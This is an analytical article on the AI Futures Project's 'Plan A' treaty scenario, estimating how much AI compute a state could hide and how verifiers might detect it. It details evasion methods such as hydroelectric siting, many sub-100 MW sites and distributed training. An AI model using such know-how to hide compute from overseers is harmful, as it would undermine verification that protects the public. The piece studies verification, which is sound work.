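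An accusation about Beijing would be unusually hard to disprove. Iran could answer the reports about Natanz by letting inspectors in, but no government would open its wartime command center to foreigners to prove it held no AI chips. The suspicion could last for years, and officials in Washington who wanted their own secret project could cite it. A researcher who found cooling towers at the site could limit the damage by publishing the images and the estimated megawatts but leaving AGI out of the headline until there was evidence of what the computers were for.

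## How large a hidden AI project could be: the AI 2040 estimate and its critics

Outsiders who can't tell what lies under a building site in Beijing can still try to estimate how much computing power a state could hide in total. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published such an estimate alongside *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and check each other's compliance. The forecasters assumed that China starts cheating a year before the agreement and that both countries act competently. They estimated that China could then hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% interval, so they saw about a 10% chance that the hidden share would be larger.

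The forecasters call Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. They say that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain very uncertain.

### Where the missing 1% comes from

The estimate starts from a count of the world's chips. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the count in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Because few factories make AI chips, the two governments could station auditors in them and follow every new chip. Most existing chips are in data centers too big to hide. The governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. They would then move the chips to licensed data centers that the other side could inspect.

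Alexander reports that the forecasters expect to find 98.5% of existing chips this way. The remaining 1.5% is about the top of their range, so his figure is close to their worst case. In discussions after publication, readers and forecasters also mentioned absolute numbers. The table compares these with the scenario's world total at the start of 2029, about 200 million H100e.

| Hidden compute | Share of 200 million H100e | What the figure represents |
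|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100e | 0.1% | Bottom of the 80% interval |
| 500,000 H100e | 0.25% | A Chinese project in one branch of the story |
| 1.5 million H100e | 0.75% | Median estimate, before allowing for later detection |
| 2.8 million H100e | 1.4% | Top of the 80% interval |
| 3 million H100e | 1.5% | Alexander's summary |

The figures are consistent, but they measure different things. The median is an estimate of how many chips China could divert, and it doesn't cover whether anyone would discover the project in the following years.

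The absolute numbers also depend on how many chips the world makes by 2029. About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, so the stock would have to slightly more than double every year to reach 200 million. If the agreement had started with the 2025 stock, China could have hidden between 20,000 and 280,000 H100e at the same percentages.

Real discrepancies suggest that the range does not overstate how much a cheater could hide. The chips missing from one importer, Megaspeed, came to about 0.56% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. An agreement would help investigators by obliging Chinese authorities to cooperate and giving ordinary companies a reason to declare their smuggled chips. But it would also give a government that planned to cheat a reason to make its records look consistent in advance.

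### Half of Abilene, or all of Colossus 2

With today's chips, even the smaller project in the table would be hard to put in one place. OpenAI's Abilene site needs about 1,180 MW for a million H100e, so 500,000 would need about 580 MW. The median of 1.5 million would need 1,740 MW and would be about the size of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest site on Epoch AI's map.

A Chinese project might have to use less efficient chips, so the next table includes Huawei chips, using Epoch AI's estimate for the Horinger site and assuming that facility power is 1.4 times IT power. It also shows how many sites a state would need if it kept each one just under 100 MW, a size at which many sites go unnoticed.

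| | 500,000 H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power, Nvidia Blackwell chips | 580 MW | 1,740 MW |
| Facility power, Huawei chips | 1,460 MW | 4,400 MW |
| Sites just under 100 MW, Blackwell | 6 | 18 |
| Sites just under 100 MW, Huawei | 15 | 44 |
| Sites of 6 MW, Blackwell | 97 | 290 |

Newer chips would make a project easier to hide because they need less power for the same computing capacity. At the rate of improvement that Scher and Thiergart cite, 500,000 H100e would need only about 140 MW in three years. A stockpile diverted over a year would probably contain chips of several ages, so its power use would fall between the figures for older and newer chips.

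One of the scenario's branches puts a covert Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, which would hide two of the signs that usually reveal a data center. The dam generates electricity on site, so the project needs no new power lines, and the river can absorb the heat. Absorbing 580 MW would warm a river flowing at 1,000 cubic meters per second by only about 0.14 degrees Celsius. The same load would use less than 3% of the Three Gorges Dam's 22,500 MW capacity, so outsiders who compared rainfall with electricity sales would be unlikely to notice the missing power. They might still notice the excavation or the trucks. The forecasters concluded that this project would probably fail too.

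### Training one model in many places

A state could avoid large sites by splitting its chips among small ones, but the sites would then have to exchange data during training. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes its own batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. All the groups then combine their changes before the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one site's changes take up 2 terabytes. Sending them over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes 160 seconds, far too long if each step should take a few seconds.

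There are two ways around this. One is to buy a much faster link. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model on chips in more than one data center, using its own network. The other is to communicate less often. In the same year, researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which each group trains alone for many steps before combining its results with the others. On small language models, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. At that rate, the 160-second transfer would add only about a third of a second to the average step.

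It is uncertain whether decentralized training works for the largest models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralized run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used proper AI chips in different places. The same post gives the Plan A forecasters' estimate that, in the extreme case, training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together, and no government could enlist that many in secret.

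The 0.1% figure is weaker evidence against a state's ability to train across sites, because a government with 18 sites could lease or lay fast fiber between them, while past attempts at decentralized training mostly had to use the internet. Only the largest training runs need all the chips at once, and plenty of a project's other work needs little communication between sites. Researchers can run separate experiments at each site. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and learns from its scores, needs huge numbers of practice attempts, which different sites can generate independently.

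Splitting up creates a different problem because any one of the sites might be discovered. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of exposure each year, independently of the others. Six sites would then have a 6% chance of at least one exposure in a year, and 97 sites a 62% chance. Over five years, the figures rise to 26% and more than 99%. The split would therefore be worthwhile only if the small sites were much harder to find than the large ones. They might well be, because a 6 MW computer room is ordinary. Finding one also would not necessarily reveal the others. But each site still needs guards, technicians and a cover story, and every additional person could leak the secret.

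### How small is too small?

The estimate matters only if a project with 0.25% or 0.75% of the world's compute could achieve something. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an open US national project could gather about 27 million H100e, which could do around 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. At the same rate, 500,000 H100e would do about 5.6 × 10^27. That is 54 times less, but still more than 250 times the compute that Epoch estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A hidden project could train large models but would struggle to train better ones than its rivals.

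The forecasters think a covert project would remain far behind for years. According to a reply in the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, it would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the agreement, even if the cheaters were highly competent. The same reply gives around a 10% chance that such a project would reach "TED-AI" undetected before 2040. TED-AI is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, a higher bar than AGI. The forecasters think there is about a 50% chance that the agreement itself will collapse or badly degrade by then.

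A reader of the scenario asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to finish what looked like one year of work. By this reader's account, in the branch with a secret Chinese project, the project reaches expert-level AI around 2043, although the laboratories had been about a year from superintelligence when the agreement stopped them. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress. The covert project has 500,000 H100e, while AI research and development had been using about half of the world's 200 million H100e, or 200 times as much as the covert project has.

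The answer depends on how fast algorithms improve and whether the hidden project can get the improvements. A simple calculation shows why. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by the same factor every year, a project that starts behind by some ratio will catch up with the old frontier after

years = ln(starting gap) / ln(yearly improvement)

The table applies this to a project 30 times behind and to another with a fifth of that project's compute, which would be 150 times behind.

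| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 30 times behind | 150 times behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 2 times | 4.9 years | 7.2 years |
| 1.4 times | 10.1 years | 14.9 years |

This calculation is much cruder than the forecasters' model, and it assumes that the project's chips last and that it can use every improvement. At threefold progress, the rate that Scher and Thiergart use, a fivefold cut in compute delays the project by only a year and a half. At 1.4-fold progress the wait exceeds ten years, which is close to Alexander's statement that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. Limiting secret projects by counting chips therefore also depends on slowing algorithmic progress.

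Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress by requiring companies to publish their research, which reduces their incentive to invest in better algorithms because competitors can copy the results. Regulators then decide which methods are safe to use. The forecasters admit that published ideas will reach secret projects, since information is hard to contain. They want companies to make progress that is hard to transfer, such as huge libraries of training exercises or software designed for particular hardware. One reader pointed out that a researcher who publishes a breakthrough still has an advantage from being first. Another said that Romeo Dean, one of the forecasters, had accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown must come from regulation, not transparency alone.

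The hidden project would also have an advantage over honest laboratories. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that a defector could quickly gain a lot by using all the published techniques that regulators had banned. The formula should therefore use the rate at which researchers discover improvements, including banned ones, which could be well above the rate at which legal AI systems improve. Scher's finding that many algorithmic innovations took little compute to develop also suggests that the rate could be higher.

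Some critics think an entirely different AI design could make the chip count nearly irrelevant. One reader noted that by a common estimate the human brain needs about one petaflop per second, roughly what one H100 provides. A project with 1.5 million H100e would then have the computing power of more than a million brains. Such estimates vary by several orders of magnitude, but even if this one were a thousand times too low, the project would have enough for more than a thousand brains. One of the forecasters replied that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and that sudden breakthroughs that work on much less compute have been rare. That argument is reasonable for the next few years but weaker for a pause of 10 or 15 years, during which a small team could keep looking for such a design.

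A project might not need to train a model if it could steal one. A finished model fits on a small drive, and two eight-chip H100 servers could run a trillion-parameter model. Under Plan A, finished models stay in guarded data centers with outside connections so slow that copying one out would take decades. Without an agreement, the companies' ordinary security would be the only obstacle to theft.

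The minimum useful size of a secret project depends on what everyone else is doing. Replying to a critic who preferred to dismantle the chip industry altogether, Kokotajlo's team argued that one with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A, because the legal laboratories would have vastly more compute and better AI. They added that if everyone else had given up their chips, the same project might work on algorithms for ten years and end up ahead of the world. In today's race, with no agreement, a state that wanted to lead would need far more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

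### Keeping it secret for ten years

A critic in the discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario thought it more than 70% likely that espionage would uncover a hidden project, at least in a world so worried about AI that it had dismantled its chip factories. He thought neither the United States nor China would try one, because both would be afraid of the technology and of being bombed. The reply was that even frightened governments can gain power by building AI slightly beyond the agreed limit, so a government that thinks AI is very dangerous will ask for a lower limit and then cheat on that one. The critic answered that countries sometimes keep promises even when cheating would benefit them.

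The forecasters also wrote that a covert project with 500,000 H100e would very likely be detected, though they were less sure of this than of their longer-term prediction. By 2040, they expect lie detectors and new ways of monitoring computers to make both governments confident that no covert project exists. This part of the plan relies on lie detectors of a quality that nobody has yet, and one of the forecasters gave them only about a two-thirds chance of arriving with expert-level AI.

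The record of nuclear treaties gives some reason for optimism about inspections. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds no known major failures in the systems that verified the INF, START and New START missile treaties, or in the global network that listens for nuclear tests. These systems detected all of the few known attempts at serious cheating, such as the development of a banned type of missile. Earlier, weaker systems did worse. Before the 1990s, the IAEA's safeguards focused on the nuclear sites that countries had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although each weapons program they missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb.

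Baker's count, like any count of secret weapons programs, leaves out those nobody discovered. The older IAEA system is also the closer comparison for a secret AI project, because a hidden cluster of chips is an undeclared site that emits only heat, whereas missiles need test flights and nuclear explosions shake the ground. Plan A addresses this by counting chips from the factory onward, so that an undeclared site would show up as chips unaccounted for. The method resembles the IAEA's accounting for uranium more than its visits to reactors, and it should work best for new chips and worst for chips sold before anyone kept a register.

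Inspectors would gain some advantages over time. A commenter on the scenario argued that untracked chips should become rarer over the years because new officials might disagree with the program and reveal it, staff might sell chips to a buy-back scheme, and intelligence agencies could keep learning more. The critic whose argument relied on espionage also believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use, which would badly hurt a project that could not buy more.

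The reply to him didn't address chips wearing out. If 10% of the chips failed each year, a project that started with 500,000 would have about 175,000 after ten years, and at 20% it would have 54,000. The managers could keep spares, run the chips gently or replace them from a secret factory, but each option reduces computing power or adds something to hide. A country that makes its own chips, as China does, is in a better position than one that has to smuggle every replacement. The forecasters worry more about when the agreement starts. They say covert projects would be much more dangerous if it began only after AI had started to automate AI research.

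### A secret inside the legal data centers

The 0.1% to 1.4% range covers only chips that inspectors cannot find. The other 98.6% or more would sit in known data centers, which a government could try to misuse without hiding any chips. A Forethought essay calls this growing stock of compute and unused software "dry tinder" and argues that a project that secretly used it to accelerate AI research could have superintelligence within a week.

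Plan A's main defense is deterrence. American data centers would move to Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones to Canada, where the United States could do the same. Each side's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other side to keep working. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the first challenge is detecting a violation quickly and reliably, since several days could be too long.

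The one-week estimate is speculative, because nobody has seen AI improve itself nearly that fast. But it shows that the inspectors' task depends on where a state cheats. They have years to find a building of hidden chips, but if a state misuses declared chips, they must find out almost immediately what the computers in a known building are doing. Outsiders have no realistic chance of doing that. They took up to three months to notice xAI's turbines in Southaven, which were outdoors and loud.

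### What is left without inspectors

Every figure in the estimate assumes that governments can read chipmakers' records, enter data centers and use spies, none of which a reporter can do. Wasil and colleagues' study of verification sorts ten methods into three groups. The first group needs little or no cooperation from the suspected state and includes satellites, energy data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. The second needs access, such as inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI companies. The third needs rules about hardware, so that chips can report where they are or how their owners use them. Outsiders can use only part of the first group, since detailed energy and financial data are mostly confidential.

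| What an agreement would provide | What an outsider can use instead | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers' customer records | Court cases, customs data, interviews with dealers | Most buyers' names |
| Auditors in chip factories | Company revenue and estimates of output | An exact total to count against |
| Inspectors inside data centers | Satellite images and permits | What the computers are for |
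| Spies and intercepted messages | Leaks to the press | Early warning |
| Protected interviews with staff | People willing to take a risk | Anyone who is too frightened |

The studies do not rank open sources highly on their own. Baker's record most strongly supports inspections with agreed rules, but it also shows that they can fail when inspectors visit only the places they know about. Scher and Thiergart also prefer chip tracking and interviews to watching buildings. Satellite images and public records are most useful early on, when inspectors can use them to decide where to go or whom to question.

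Epoch AI's estimated range for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 equals about 1.5 to 8% of the world's stock at that time. Even the low end slightly exceeds the 1.4% that the forecasters think China could hide under a working agreement, and the high end is nearly six times as much. Most of the smuggled chips probably went to ordinary companies, so the figures measure only how many chips outsiders cannot account for.

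A government under no agreement would not need smuggled chips. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100e. If Beijing ordered Chinese technology companies to set aside a quarter of that, it would have the 500,000 H100e in the forecasters' story, in buildings that already appear in press releases and satellite images. It could use rented computing time in the same way. Counting the chips would reveal no discrepancy, because nobody would have promised to declare them.

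Without an agreement, a state can also build a large AI data center openly, which removes most of the limits on size. Under Plan A, an undeclared cluster is itself a violation, so a photograph of cooling equipment in the wrong place would be strong evidence of cheating, whereas today it would show a building its owner is entitled to operate. The forecasters' upper limit of 1.4% is therefore useful to a government deciding whether to sign a treaty, but the whole stock of compute the state could command is a better starting point for a journalist looking for a secret project in 2026.
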